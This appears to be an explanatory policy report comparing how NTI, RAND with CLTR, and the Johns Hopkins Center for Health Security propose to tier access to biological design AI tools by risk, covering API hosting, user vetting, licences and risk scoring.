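# How NTI, RAND and Johns Hopkins would tie the release of biological design tools to their risk

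## Biological design tools and the ways they can be released

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological systems. Scientists use them to search for drugs, develop vaccines and improve crops. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, cites a model that in 2025 produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which could lead to new therapies.

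A few of these tools could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, often through the same ability that makes them useful. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, give the example of software that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers want those estimates, but someone trying to design a more dangerous variant might want them too.

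Anyone who builds such a tool therefore has to choose between letting anyone download it and keeping some control over who uses it. Three institutions have proposed ways to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), for which Carter and Butchello wrote, is a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. RAND, a large American policy research organisation, did part of its work on this subject through its European arm and with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research centre on epidemics and biosecurity.

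NTI calls the models "biological AI tools" and Johns Hopkins calls them "biological AI models". The two terms cover nearly the same models. NTI's term refers to tools trained on biological data and intended for biology. The Johns Hopkins definition, in *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), also includes models "capable of meaningfully manipulating" a lot of biological data, which could cover a general chatbot that is good at biology.

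### What the tools take in and give out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A genome can be written the same way with four letters. A protein language model, such as EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, learns from very large collections of protein strings which letters tend to occur together, much as a chatbot learns from text. It can suggest letters to fill gaps in a sequence or score how plausible a complete protein looks. A manufacturer whose detergent enzyme breaks down in hot water could use such a model to choose which changes to the enzyme to test.

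Genome language models, such as Evo and its successor Evo 2, do the same with DNA. They take a stretch of genome and produce a likely continuation or a score. A geneticist might use one to judge whether a single changed letter in a patient's gene is likely to be harmful. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Evo's developers, who also mention using it to search for biomarkers and drug targets.

Structure predictors take a protein's amino acid sequence and estimate the positions of its atoms once the chain has folded. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best known. A chemist can search the predicted shape of a human protein for a pocket where a drug molecule might fit.

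Pathogen-property predictors use the sequence of a virus or bacterium, or of one of its proteins, to estimate traits such as whether people's existing immunity will still work against it. A public health laboratory might use one when choosing the strains for next winter's flu vaccine.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, a set of slides from RAND Europe, divides biological design tools into eight categories by task. These range from the design of viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes into cells, for instance in gene therapy) to software that plans and automates experiments. Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some tools do one narrow job and others do many. A single model can therefore fall into several categories. A design tool produces a computer file, and somebody still has to make what it describes in a laboratory and test whether it works.

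### Code, training data and weights

A developer can publish or withhold three parts of a model separately. The code specifies the model's architecture and algorithms. Carter and Butchello note that code alone may be enough for a peer reviewer to judge the developer's contribution, but the model can't make predictions until someone trains it. With the training data alone, a user can study the biology directly or train a different model. A competent user with the code, the data and enough computing power can build a model that performs as well as the original.

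The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. They are close to useless without the matching code needed to run them. Code and weights together are the finished model, so a user who has both can skip the training. Someone who holds all three parts can run the model, check how the developer built it, fine-tune it (train it further on new data, which can add abilities the developer left out) and share it with others without the developer knowing.

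Carter and Butchello accept publishing the code and data but withholding the weights as a compromise when training costs more than users can afford. Many of these tools cost less than that to train. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, put the cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source structure predictor, at about $10,000. Withholding the data can be a firmer barrier, at least when the data come from the developer's own experiments and nobody else has them. One of NTI's interviewees even called biological AI tools a condensed form of their training data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives that view some support, because it expects such tools to keep needing large datasets to learn patterns from.

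### Full release, approved download and API access

Full release makes a tool's code, data and weights available for anyone to download. A developer can instead let only approved users download the model, usually under a licence, or keep the model on a host's computers and let users send it queries through an application programming interface (API). Both of these options can be forms of managed access, which means letting only users who meet stated criteria obtain or use a tool.

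| | Full release | Download by approved users | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | Code, training data and weights | Some or all of the same files | Only the model's outputs |
| What the user can do | Run, alter, fine-tune and share the model | The same in practice, though the licence may forbid some of it | Send queries, and fine-tune if the host offers it |
| What the developer can still do | Publish a newer version | Turn down applicants, and pursue known users who break the licence | Check users, monitor queries, refuse requests, withdraw the model |

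Developers already combine these arrangements. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3 on its server, but gives the weights only to people who can show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. Companies have commercial reasons to restrict access to their models, but Carter and Butchello report that worries about misuse often influence these decisions too.

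Carter and Butchello doubt that full release serves the most scientists. A downloaded model does little for a biologist who lacks the hardware to run it or the skill to install it, and a well-made API removes both obstacles. Their argument holds for people who only want the model's output. It is weaker for a reviewer who wants to reproduce a published result or a group that wants to redesign the model, and Carter and Butchello accept these as legitimate reasons for wanting the files.

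The main difference between full release and the alternatives is that nobody can undo a full release. Once other people have copied the files, they can keep using and sharing them even if the original page is taken down. The developer cannot correct those copies or switch them off. A user who has the code and weights can also remove built-in safeguards, such as a watermark or a filter that screens requests. Even leaving sensitive material out of the training data protects a published model only until someone trains it on that material. Evo's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and then published the weights. Within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. The virus family they used was benign, but Evo's developers could not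 have prevented someone from doing the same with a harmful one.

A developer who starts with restricted access can loosen it later, but one who publishes the weights cannot take them back. Google DeepMind loosened access to AlphaFold 3 in 2024, opening the server in May and giving academics the weights in November. Approved download is also closer to full release than it seems, because a single user can break the licence and post the weights for everyone.

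### Why rules for chatbots fit badly

Most public argument about AI and biological weapons has been about frontier chatbots, the most capable general-purpose language models. Specialised tools raise a separate worry. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that off-the-shelf ChatGPT or Claude is not the concern behind proposals to control biological data.

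Regulators have often used computing power to decide which models deserve scrutiny, because language models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Moulange and colleagues compare RoseTTAFold's training cost of $10,000 with a reported $63 million for GPT-4, the leading language model of the time. A rule aimed at training runs as large as GPT-4's would miss nearly every biological design tool. The United States set a lower threshold for biology in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Halstead counted three publicly known models above that threshold, and the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that genome models have passed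 the threshold since then, so the most advanced tools may not stay inexpensive to train. Halstead also objects that biological tools differ so much from one another that the size of a training run is probably a poor guide to which of them are risky, and this objection would still apply if training costs rose.

The developers of biological tools are also more scattered than those of frontier chatbots, which come from a handful of companies that a government can bring together in one meeting. Zakaria's slides count 1,131 biological tools from 76 countries. An older and much smaller sample suggests that the leading work is more concentrated. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 83% of 59 publications on biological models had an author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany, and that 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computation had an American author. Many developers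 work in universities, where publishing a model's weights is normal and helps a career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, predicts that most such committees would give little credit for a managed release.

A company can train a chatbot to decline a request for dangerous advice because the request and the answer are both in ordinary language. A biological design tool instead returns a sequence, a structure or a score, and its input is often just another string of letters, with no hint of why the user wants the result. Biological design tools are also harder to test. Testers mostly probe a chatbot for hazardous knowledge that experts already have. With a biological tool, Halstead points out, they might have to produce a new hazardous design and then run risky experiments to learn whether it works.

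The two kinds of system are converging. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange, now at CLTR, expects people to take their biology questions to AI agents, which will run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. Zakaria warns in his slides that such links could lower the barriers to misuse. Refusals built into the agent would then apply to people who use the tools through it, but not to skilled users who download the tools and run them directly.

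### The documents and the people behind them

Johns Hopkins published first, in August 2024, when Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should require evaluation of a narrow class of advanced biological models before release. Pannu and colleagues followed in May 2025 with a short list of "capabilities of concern" that could contribute to a pandemic-scale event. On 9 September 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, by Toby Webster and colleagues, which sorts leading tools into Red, Amber and Green by need for action. NTI published its framework, which has four risk levels, in January 2026.

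Johns Hopkins researchers returned to the subject on 5 February 2026, again in *Science*, with *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026). It proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, five tiers for controlling new pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) set out the technical version. RAND is turning its index into a continuously updated platform, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

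These proposals are not independent. Carter and Butchello adapted NTI's table of misuse scenarios, which is meant to help developers judge their own tools, from the Global Risk Index. They alone wrote the NTI report, but their list of project participants includes Webster and three colleagues from RAND and RAND Europe, two people from CLTR, and Pannu and Moritz Hanke from Johns Hopkins. Webster and Allison Berke of RAND also co-wrote the technical paper on data levels with Pannu and Hanke, though neither Webster nor Berke co-wrote the *Science* article. Hanke is also on the team for RAND's observatory.

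NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two other organisations (2024) also sent joint comments to a US commission on biotechnology. RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris in February 2025. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, participants strongly supported rules that tie a concrete trigger to a response fixed beforehand.

This kind of overlap is common in a small field and may well have improved the drafts. But it means that agreement among the three counts for less than if separate teams had reached the same view independently. When NTI and RAND name the same misuse scenarios, they are largely drawing on the same list.

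The three proposals classify different things. NTI sets out which users may have which kind of access to a tool at a given level of risk. RAND ranks tools by how much they need action, and a Red rating does not bar anyone from using a tool. Johns Hopkins selects a few dangerous capabilities for testing and sorts the data from which a model could learn them into tiers. NTI's risk level 3 applies to a model, so it is not equivalent to Johns Hopkins's Biosecurity Data Level 3, which applies to a dataset that may not yet have been used to train any model.

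## NTI's proposal: four risk levels that set who may use a tool

In 2024 NTI examined protections that developers could build into biological design tools, such as software that screens requests and refuses dangerous ones. Because users can remove some of these protections from a published model, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) recommended a written framework for managed access. NTI published one by Carter and Butchello in January 2026.

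The pair first interviewed six developers and funders who had restricted, or considered restricting, access to a tool or dataset. They drafted the framework from these interviews, discussed it with 15 more people, and took comments on a full draft at an online workshop on 24 September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed, though they do not necessarily share all the report's views.

### Why NTI wants tiers and APIs

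Carter and Butchello want riskier tools to have stricter checks on users, and they want any scientist with a legitimate use to be able to pass them. Many biological tools add little to the risk of misuse, so restricting all of them would hinder science considerably and improve safety only slightly. People who need the riskier tools, including those who prepare for pandemics, must still be able to use them.

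These aims conflict if a developer can only hand over the files or refuse. NTI's solution is an API, which is easier to use than a downloaded model and lets the host see how people use it. Carter and colleagues argued that many scientists need only a tool's output, while a few developers need the model itself. They pointed to Pathogenwatch, a website for analysing pathogen genomes. Its software is open source, but people use it almost exclusively through the website, which is easier to work with and displays results better. This suggests that convenience can draw people to a hosted tool, although Pathogenwatch lets them change little about the analysis.

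NTI's framework includes a way to obtain the full model at every risk level. A framework that offered scientists only API access would probably provoke protests like those in 2024, when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without requiring Google DeepMind to release the code. Protein designers objected even though they could use the company's free server.

### The access table

For each of the four risk levels, the framework's central table sets out who may have the full model and who may use it through an API.

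| NTI risk level | Full model (code, training data and weights) | API access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | People whose identity and affiliation the developer has checked | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | People who pass those checks and have a reason to use the tool | People whose identity and affiliation the host has checked |
| 4 (high) | People who pass those checks and have a specific project that requires the tool | People who pass those checks and have a reason to use the tool |

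At levels 2 to 4, users who reach a tool through an API face the check that applies to full models one level lower. Level 1 has no check in either case. In return for the lighter check, the host is supposed to oversee how people use the tool. A university group with a level 3 tool and nobody to interview applicants could offer it through an API and check only who they are and where they work, provided it could pay for the hosting.

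Carter and Butchello would let a developer post the whole model for anyone to download only at level 1. In their table, identity checks on full downloads start at level 2, which NTI calls low risk. The framework is therefore broader than some descriptions of it. In the announcement of the report, NTI senior adviser Jaime Yassif described managed access as something to apply "in a targeted way to the most powerful models".

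The table does not bar release at any level. Even at level 4, someone with a vetted project can obtain the code, training data and weights, because Carter and Butchello accept that there are legitimate scientific reasons for wanting them, such as peer review. They suggest that developers of level 3 and 4 tools could provide "full access" to the weights inside a protected computing environment that blocks downloads. One US national laboratory they interviewed is already stricter than the table, letting outsiders use its most sensitive systems only on site and under supervision.

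### The checks on users

At level 1 the developer checks nothing. At level 2 an automated system confirms that the applicant's email address or phone number works, and someone checks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation can establish the link. If the developer has never heard of the institution, it can look for a website or other public information.

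Biologists already tolerate similar checks. Users of GISAID, a database through which laboratories share virus sequences, have to register with an institutional address and accept its terms. Many of NTI's interviewees thought simple registration could reduce risk without burdening users much. But some of them had already adopted managed access or seriously considered it, and scientists who had done neither might find registration more of a nuisance.

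Level 3 adds firmer proof of identity, through a phone call, a video call or government ID. The developer also looks for signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances, an ORCID record (a public profile of a researcher's work) or an employer with a relevant mission. If none of these is enough, the developer can accept a reasonable explanation. The applicant should also complete training in protecting such tools from misuse, where a course exists.

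The table requires level 3 users to have "a reason to access the tool", but the checks at that level mostly concern who the applicant is. The developer examines the work itself only at level 4, where it asks for a grant or other funding document, checks that the institution supports or oversees the project, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. A respectable scientist with a weak reason could plausibly get a level 3 tool but would have much more trouble getting a level 4 tool.

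### The comparison with DNA synthesis

Carter and Butchello based much of this on the practices of companies that make DNA to order. Responsible companies compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer. NTI's level 2 resembles their treatment of customers who order harmless sequences, while levels 3 and 4 draw on what they do when an order matches something dangerous. The companies often go further with those orders than NTI does even at level 4, and may ask for documents proving that the customer's institution is genuine and a signed approval from its biosafety officer.

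NTI's checks are milder than those for DNA orders because a DNA company ships physical material, whereas a design tool supplies only a file. Carter and Butchello accept that a tool that also controls laboratory robots may need more oversight than these checks provide.

The comparison with DNA companies fits APIs better than downloads. A DNA company decides on each order separately, so it can later refuse a customer it has already served. A developer who hosts a tool can likewise decide on each query. A developer who gives a user the weights decides only once, and the user can then run the model as often as they like, for purposes they never mentioned.

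The comparison may also make DNA screening look more settled than it is. A 2026 opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, calls for more consistent customer verification. On 5 November 2026, after the article appeared, the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

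A federal agency will also maintain the list of DNA sequences that count as dangerous. NTI's framework is voluntary, and developers who follow it have no such list for AI tools.

### Licences, monitoring and shared platforms

Checking users before giving them a tool does little if the first approved user can pass the files to anyone, so NTI matches licence terms to the risk level. A level 1 tool can carry an ordinary open-source licence, which lets people modify and redistribute it. At level 2, the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. In practice, the person who passes on the tool would have to check the recipient. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid further sharing.

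For the higher risk levels, Carter and Butchello suggest asking users for a signature, since people click through online terms without much thought. They also want clauses that forbid users from removing built-in safeguards. No standard licence for biological AI tools exists yet, and the small organisations they interviewed worried about legal fees, so Carter and Butchello ask funders to pay for licence templates.

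An API host can monitor how people use a tool instead of relying on their promises. It can count each user's queries, look for unusual patterns, and ask heavy users for more proof of identity. It can also screen requests and flag one if, for example, someone asks a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. The host might then question the user, refuse the request or, as a few participants proposed, refer the case to the police. If the host lets users fine-tune the model, it can monitor that too.

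Carter and Butchello concede that many of these methods are underdeveloped. This is a weakness in the access table, which lets hosts relax their checks on users in exchange for oversight that they may not yet know how to carry out. The problem is clearest at level 2, where anyone can use a tool through an API without any check, even though some interviewees thought that basic checks on API users would help keep chatbots and other automated software out of biological tools.

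Managing access takes staff time, and a small academic laboratory could set up registration for a level 2 tool and then lose the person who ran it. Carter and Butchello therefore favour shared platforms that host many tools and vet users on the developers' behalf. For high-risk tools, they prefer a platform that serves an existing community, such as the groups a single funder supports, because its staff may already know the applicants and their projects. For low-risk tools, they imagine a larger, more open platform where biologists could compare similar models. Funders could attract developers to either kind by offering free or cheap computing to those who follow the framework.

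### How a developer assigns a level

A thorough assessment would cover what the tool can do and how likely someone is to succeed in using it to cause harm. That likelihood depends on who might try and what else they would need, and few academic developers know much about either. Carter and Butchello recommend that developers work with biosecurity experts where possible, and they provide a simpler method for those who can't.

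The developer starts with a list of misuse scenarios that NTI adapted from the Global Risk Index. It covers eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- design of small biological molecules
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- host–pathogen interaction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- planning, simulation and automation of experiments

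Each category has one to three scenarios, described in general terms. For instance, the developer of a tool that predicts pathogen properties considers whether the tool could identify traits that would make a pathogen more harmful. The more fully a tool could bring about a scenario, the higher its risk level should be.

Three further features can raise a tool's risk level, one of which is new experimental data. A model trained on public data is less likely to do something no other model can, because everybody has access to the same data. Data from a developer's own experiments may give a model a rare ability, especially if they concern pathogens. Carter and Butchello would consider a high level for a model whose developers generate such data on a large scale, or run repeated rounds of experiments to improve the model.

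A tool may also deserve a higher level if it can produce working designs that look very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work. Finally, a model that makes useful predictions or designs across many kinds of organism may rank above one that handles a single virus or protein family.

NTI gives one example for each level.

| NTI risk level | NTI's example |
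|---|---|
| 1 | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules |
| 2 | A large general model of protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, with no experimental validation |
| 3 | A model that designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy, so that patients' existing immunity does not block the treatment, and that is unlikely to work for other viruses |
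| 4 | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do |

In these examples, what a model does seems to affect its level more than how many risk features it has. The general model at level 2 has the widest range of the four, but nobody has shown in a laboratory that its designs work. The gene therapy model is one level higher despite its narrow range, because getting past immunity is closer to one of the misuse scenarios. Its developers want to help patients whose immune systems would otherwise defeat the treatment, but NTI would still have them vet anyone who wants the files.

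The three features leave out ease of fine-tuning, a notable omission for level 2 given how quickly other scientists fine-tuned Evo. NTI's access table offsets this a little, because the people who download a level 2 model would be identifiable.

### One researcher, two routes

Suppose a researcher at a small gene therapy institute wants to use the level 3 model in NTI's example. The institute opened two years ago, its staff use ordinary webmail accounts, and she has published one paper.

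If she asks for the full model, the developer first confirms that her email address or phone number works. She has no institutional email address, so she explains her affiliation and sends a link to the institute's website. The developer then calls her by video or asks for her passport, and looks for evidence that she is a working scientist. Her single paper may be enough. If it isn't, the developer can consider the institute's mission or ask her for an explanation. She takes a training course if there is one and signs a licence that forbids her to share the tool.

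She then receives the files and needs suitable hardware and someone who can install the software. Once it runs, she can inspect the model and fine-tune it on the institute's own data without the developer seeing any of this. She doesn't have to provide a grant or a project plan, because NTI would ask for one only if the tool were at level 4.

For API access, the checks end with her affiliation. She doesn't need the video call, the passport or the publication record, and she can send queries from her own laptop. But the host sees her activity, and if she submits thousands of requests overnight, it may ask for the proof it skipped at the start. She can fine-tune the model only if the host offers that, and she can't examine how it works inside.

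The API lets this researcher avoid the checks she would find hardest to pass, and it saves her the cost of a computer. It would not suit a colleague who wanted to reproduce the developer's published results. An API may also not be available, because NTI encourages developers to provide one but does not require it.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

NTI gives no score, test result or cut-off to separate the levels. It tells developers that a feature "may warrant" a higher level and leaves the decision to them. If the developers of the general model in the level 2 example made a few of its designs in a laboratory and found that they worked, the model would have validated designs as well as a wide range. It might then belong at level 3 or level 4, or it might stay at level 2 if the designs were harmless enzymes. Two careful developers could disagree about the level, and therefore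 about whether users may share the model.

The line between levels 1 and 2 matters most, because at level 1 anyone may download everything and the developer cannot reverse the decision. This is a good reason to choose the higher level when in doubt, but NTI's guidance has no such rule.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge the vagueness, write that nobody has established best practices for evaluating these tools, and present their method as a starting point. They keep the access table separate from the method for assigning levels so that experts can improve the method without rewriting the access rules. In the meantime, they refer developers to the more detailed definitions in the Global Risk Index and ask funders to pay for public scoring guides that biosecurity experts have vetted.

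That is a fair defence of a first attempt, since a precise threshold can still be a bad one, as the American rule based on computing power showed. But developers can't use the access table to make consistent decisions until they agree on what the levels mean.

Even with better tests, somebody will still have to judge how much a result should count towards a tool's risk level. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, set up a working group on how to evaluate biological capabilities. According to NTI's project overview (2026), an evaluation may examine a model, a complete system, its safeguards or the performance of people who use it, and each type supports different conclusions. The overview adds that "none of these evaluations directly measure biological risk".

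### Who counts as a legitimate user

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions, who are more likely to have a recognised institutional email address, a long list of publications and colleagues who can vouch for them. A good scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have none of these. If the checks kept such scientists out, the tools would be least available in some of the places where a laboratory might first detect an outbreak.

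Carter and Butchello raise this problem, as did several of their interviewees. Their main response is to make the checks flexible, so that at levels 2 and 3 an applicant without the usual credentials can offer an explanation. One interviewee wanted a person to read each application because an automated check would reject anyone who didn't fit the pattern. Another asked for free or cheap access for all legitimate users. APIs also help because they come with lighter checks.

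The flexible option that admits honest but unknown scientists also gives impostors their best chance, because an explanation is much easier to invent than a publication record. A human reviewer can recognise unusual merit, but will be slower than an automated rule and may trust familiar institutions just as readily. Carter and Butchello admit that the system ultimately depends on the good faith and diligence of whoever makes the decisions.

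The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is now working on the same problem. It is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine and has hired the NTI framework's lead author as a biosecurity consultant. In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa held a workshop in Nairobi. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that participants wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local context, and wanted representative and transparent bodies to oversee those decisions.

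This goes further than NTI's framework, which deals more with what evidence applicants can offer than with who should assess it. But Carter and Olsen want CEPI to define clear, objective criteria in advance, and these may be hard to reconcile with decisions that vary by context. Publishing a list of several accepted kinds of evidence, and letting people who have none of them appeal, might satisfy both demands. NTI's alternatives to an institutional email address are a modest version of such a list, though the framework sets out no appeal procedure.

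Some legitimate users may stay away even if they could pass the screening. One of NTI's interviewees said that scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought that researchers abroad would hesitate to use a platform run by the US government. Both groups would need to trust whoever kept the records, so more flexible criteria would not reassure them.

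### What NTI has done since January 2026

When it released the framework, NTI promised to work with others on clearer risk tiers and to "explore the possibility" of a platform that would demonstrate managed access. A month later Yassif was more definite, writing that NTI's next steps were to define the tiers clearly and to build the platform with other organisations.

Neither appears to have been published or opened by early December 2026. In a review of its work on 17 September, NTI still referred to a "proposed framework for managed access" and mentioned no newer version. The closest NTI has come to progress on the tiers is its working group with Concordia AI, whose members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI hopes the group will find good ways to use test results in decisions about access and release. However, the overview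 describes work on evaluation practice and contains no commitment to a new set of levels.

CEPI may test tiered access before NTI does. It plans to sort the data and tools on its platform by their potential for misuse and to verify users more strictly as the risk rises. RAND is helping it identify misuse scenarios. Technical development has only just begun, and the platform will be an imperfect trial of NTI's table because people who need its full range of data and tools will have contracts and a close relationship with CEPI. A developer who posts a model online will find it harder to verify applicants, since most of them will be strangers.

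## RAND's proposal: scoring tools to find those that need action

NTI wrote its framework for a developer deciding who may use a single tool. A government official must first find out which few of the more than a thousand biological design tools deserve attention. RAND and CLTR created the Global Risk Index to help with that search.

### Why RAND starts with a search

According to Zakaria, the Index aims to describe the current leading tools and to develop a structured, repeatable way of assessing them. If assessors ask the same questions about each new batch of tools, a government can see whether the number of worrying tools is rising from year to year, which one expert's opinion of one tool can't show.

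Governments can slow the development of frontier chatbots by restricting hardware exports. According to Zakaria's slides, biological design tools often escape these restrictions because many are cheap to train.

Developers also need help working out which tools add to biosecurity risks, but Carter and Butchello found few resources for doing so.

RAND reports that participants in the Paris workshop had also asked for specific, measurable indicators of risk that would trigger responses decided in advance. The Index provides an indicator but does not attach a fixed response to it.

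### From 1,131 tools to 57

Webster and colleagues first defined eight categories of tool, which NTI later used. They then searched for tools and narrowed the results twice. Zakaria's slides give the numbers.

| Stage | Tools | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,131 | Combined 890 tools from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search |
| Shortlist | 367 | Kept the tools that might have frontier capabilities |
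| Final set | 57 | Picked a small set with varied tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities |

"Frontier" here means among the most capable biological tools. Such a tool may still be tiny next to a frontier chatbot.

The second cut limits how far the results generalise. The team scored 57 of the shortlisted tools, about one in six, and left 310 unscored. Because it wanted variety, it may have passed over some tools that were similar to ones it had already chosen, so a tool's absence from the final set is not evidence that it is safe. The share of worrying tools among the 57 also can't be assumed to hold for all 1,131, because the team deliberately looked for the most capable ones.

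The team found that all eight categories of tools were growing rapidly. The 57 finalists came from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research. At that pace, a list of leading tools could be badly out of date within two years.

### Two scores and a colour

Each of the 57 tools received two scores. The first, misuse-relevant capability, covers what the tool can do that would help someone cause biological harm. The second, maturity and availability, covers roughly how well developed the tool is and how easily people can get it.

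The team combined the two into a single rating. Red means "recommended action", Amber means "consider action" and Green means no immediate action is required.

Zakaria's slides do not include the rule for combining the scores, but part of it can be inferred from the published results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study whose figures match the Index, and attributes the high misuse potential of its top-rated tools to both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. So both scores count towards a Red rating. According to the same passage, 61.5% of those tools were fully open source, which is eight out of 13. A tool does not have to be fully open to be rated Red, since the other five were not.

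Suppose a university group has built a model that scores high for misuse-relevant capability but low for maturity and availability, because it is an early version that runs only on the group's own computers. The combined rating might be Amber. Over the next year the group improves the software, writes a manual and posts the code and weights online. If the model's abilities have not changed, its capability score stays the same, but its maturity and availability score is now high, and the combined rating could move to Red.

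Suppose thousands of people have downloaded a second tool that has almost no misuse-relevant capability. If the rule were a simple average, the tool's popularity alone could raise it to Amber. A rule that kept every low-capability tool at Green would make more sense, because there is little reason to follow up a popular tool that can't help anyone cause harm. The choice of rule can therefore change a tool's colour even when assessors agree on both of its scores.

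### What the Index found

RAND reports that 13 of the 57 tools were Red and 15 were Amber. The remaining 29, just over half, needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could do things such as predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

These results support RAND's view that the first task is to pick out individual tools. Even among some of the most advanced tools, the assessors found no reason for immediate action on about half. A rule that restricted every leading biological tool would restrict those too.

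Restricting a whole category of tools would be nearly as crude. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein engineering had the most items for immediate action in the Index. But that category also includes the sort of software a manufacturer would use to improve a detergent enzyme.

The eight open Red tools pose the biggest problem for controlling access, because people may already have copies of them. These tools may also lack built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey, of 375 biological AI tools, in which only 3% had any safeguards. That survey covered a different set of tools, so it doesn't show how many of the 13 had safeguards, but it suggests that safeguards are rare.

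### What should follow a Red rating

A Red rating calls for follow-up, but it does not by itself mean that the developer should withhold the weights, vet users or move the tool to an API.

Zakaria's slides recommend urgently assessing the priority tools more deeply, through direct tests and red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful results from a system. The slides also call for investment in technical safeguards and oversight, regular reassessment, and coordination between governments. For Amber tools, RAND recommends a case-by-case follow-up assessment.

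An in-depth assessment might lead to restricted access, but it might also show that the tool performs worse than its developers claimed or that a safeguard would deal with the problem. Zakaria recommends adding cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling (working out who might misuse a tool, and how) to future assessments. An access decision would need both, because the two scores don't measure what scientists would lose if a tool became harder to get or which people a restriction would stop.

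A Red rating also has no obvious legal effect. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to protein engineering tools. They found no enforceable requirement that would take effect when a tool produces a design, before anyone makes the physical material. The review is preliminary, since they did it at a hackathon in April 2026 without an independent legal check. But it suggests that officials in either country would have few formal powers to restrict the release of a protein design tool rated Red.

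### A second score, for changes to viruses

In February 2026 RAND published a different scoring method in *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. It covers the use of AI to modify five viral functions, including host range (the species a virus can infect) and transmission. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the same title, the method's two axes are how severe the result of a modification could be and how much technical ability a person would need to achieve it.

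| | Global Risk Index | Risk-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor scores | A piece of software | A use of AI to change a viral function |
| First measure | Misuse-relevant capability | Severity of the result |
| Second measure | Maturity and availability | Technical ability the person needs |
| What the result is for | Choosing tools for follow-up | A basis for regulatory red lines and conditions on federal funding |

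Scoring severity and skill separately shows differences that a single rating can hide. For example, one modification might have very severe results but require a well-equipped team of specialists, while another might have milder results but be within a graduate student's ability. A combined score might rate the two equally. With separate scores, a government can see that the first calls for attention to a few capable groups, while the second calls for measures that reach many more people.

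It also makes the effect of AI easier to track. A better tool may reduce the skill needed to cause a particular result without changing how severe that result is. Researchers call this help "uplift", and the RAND method measures how much of it AI gives less skilled people. The RAND team concluded that the technical barriers will keep falling as AI tools become more accessible.

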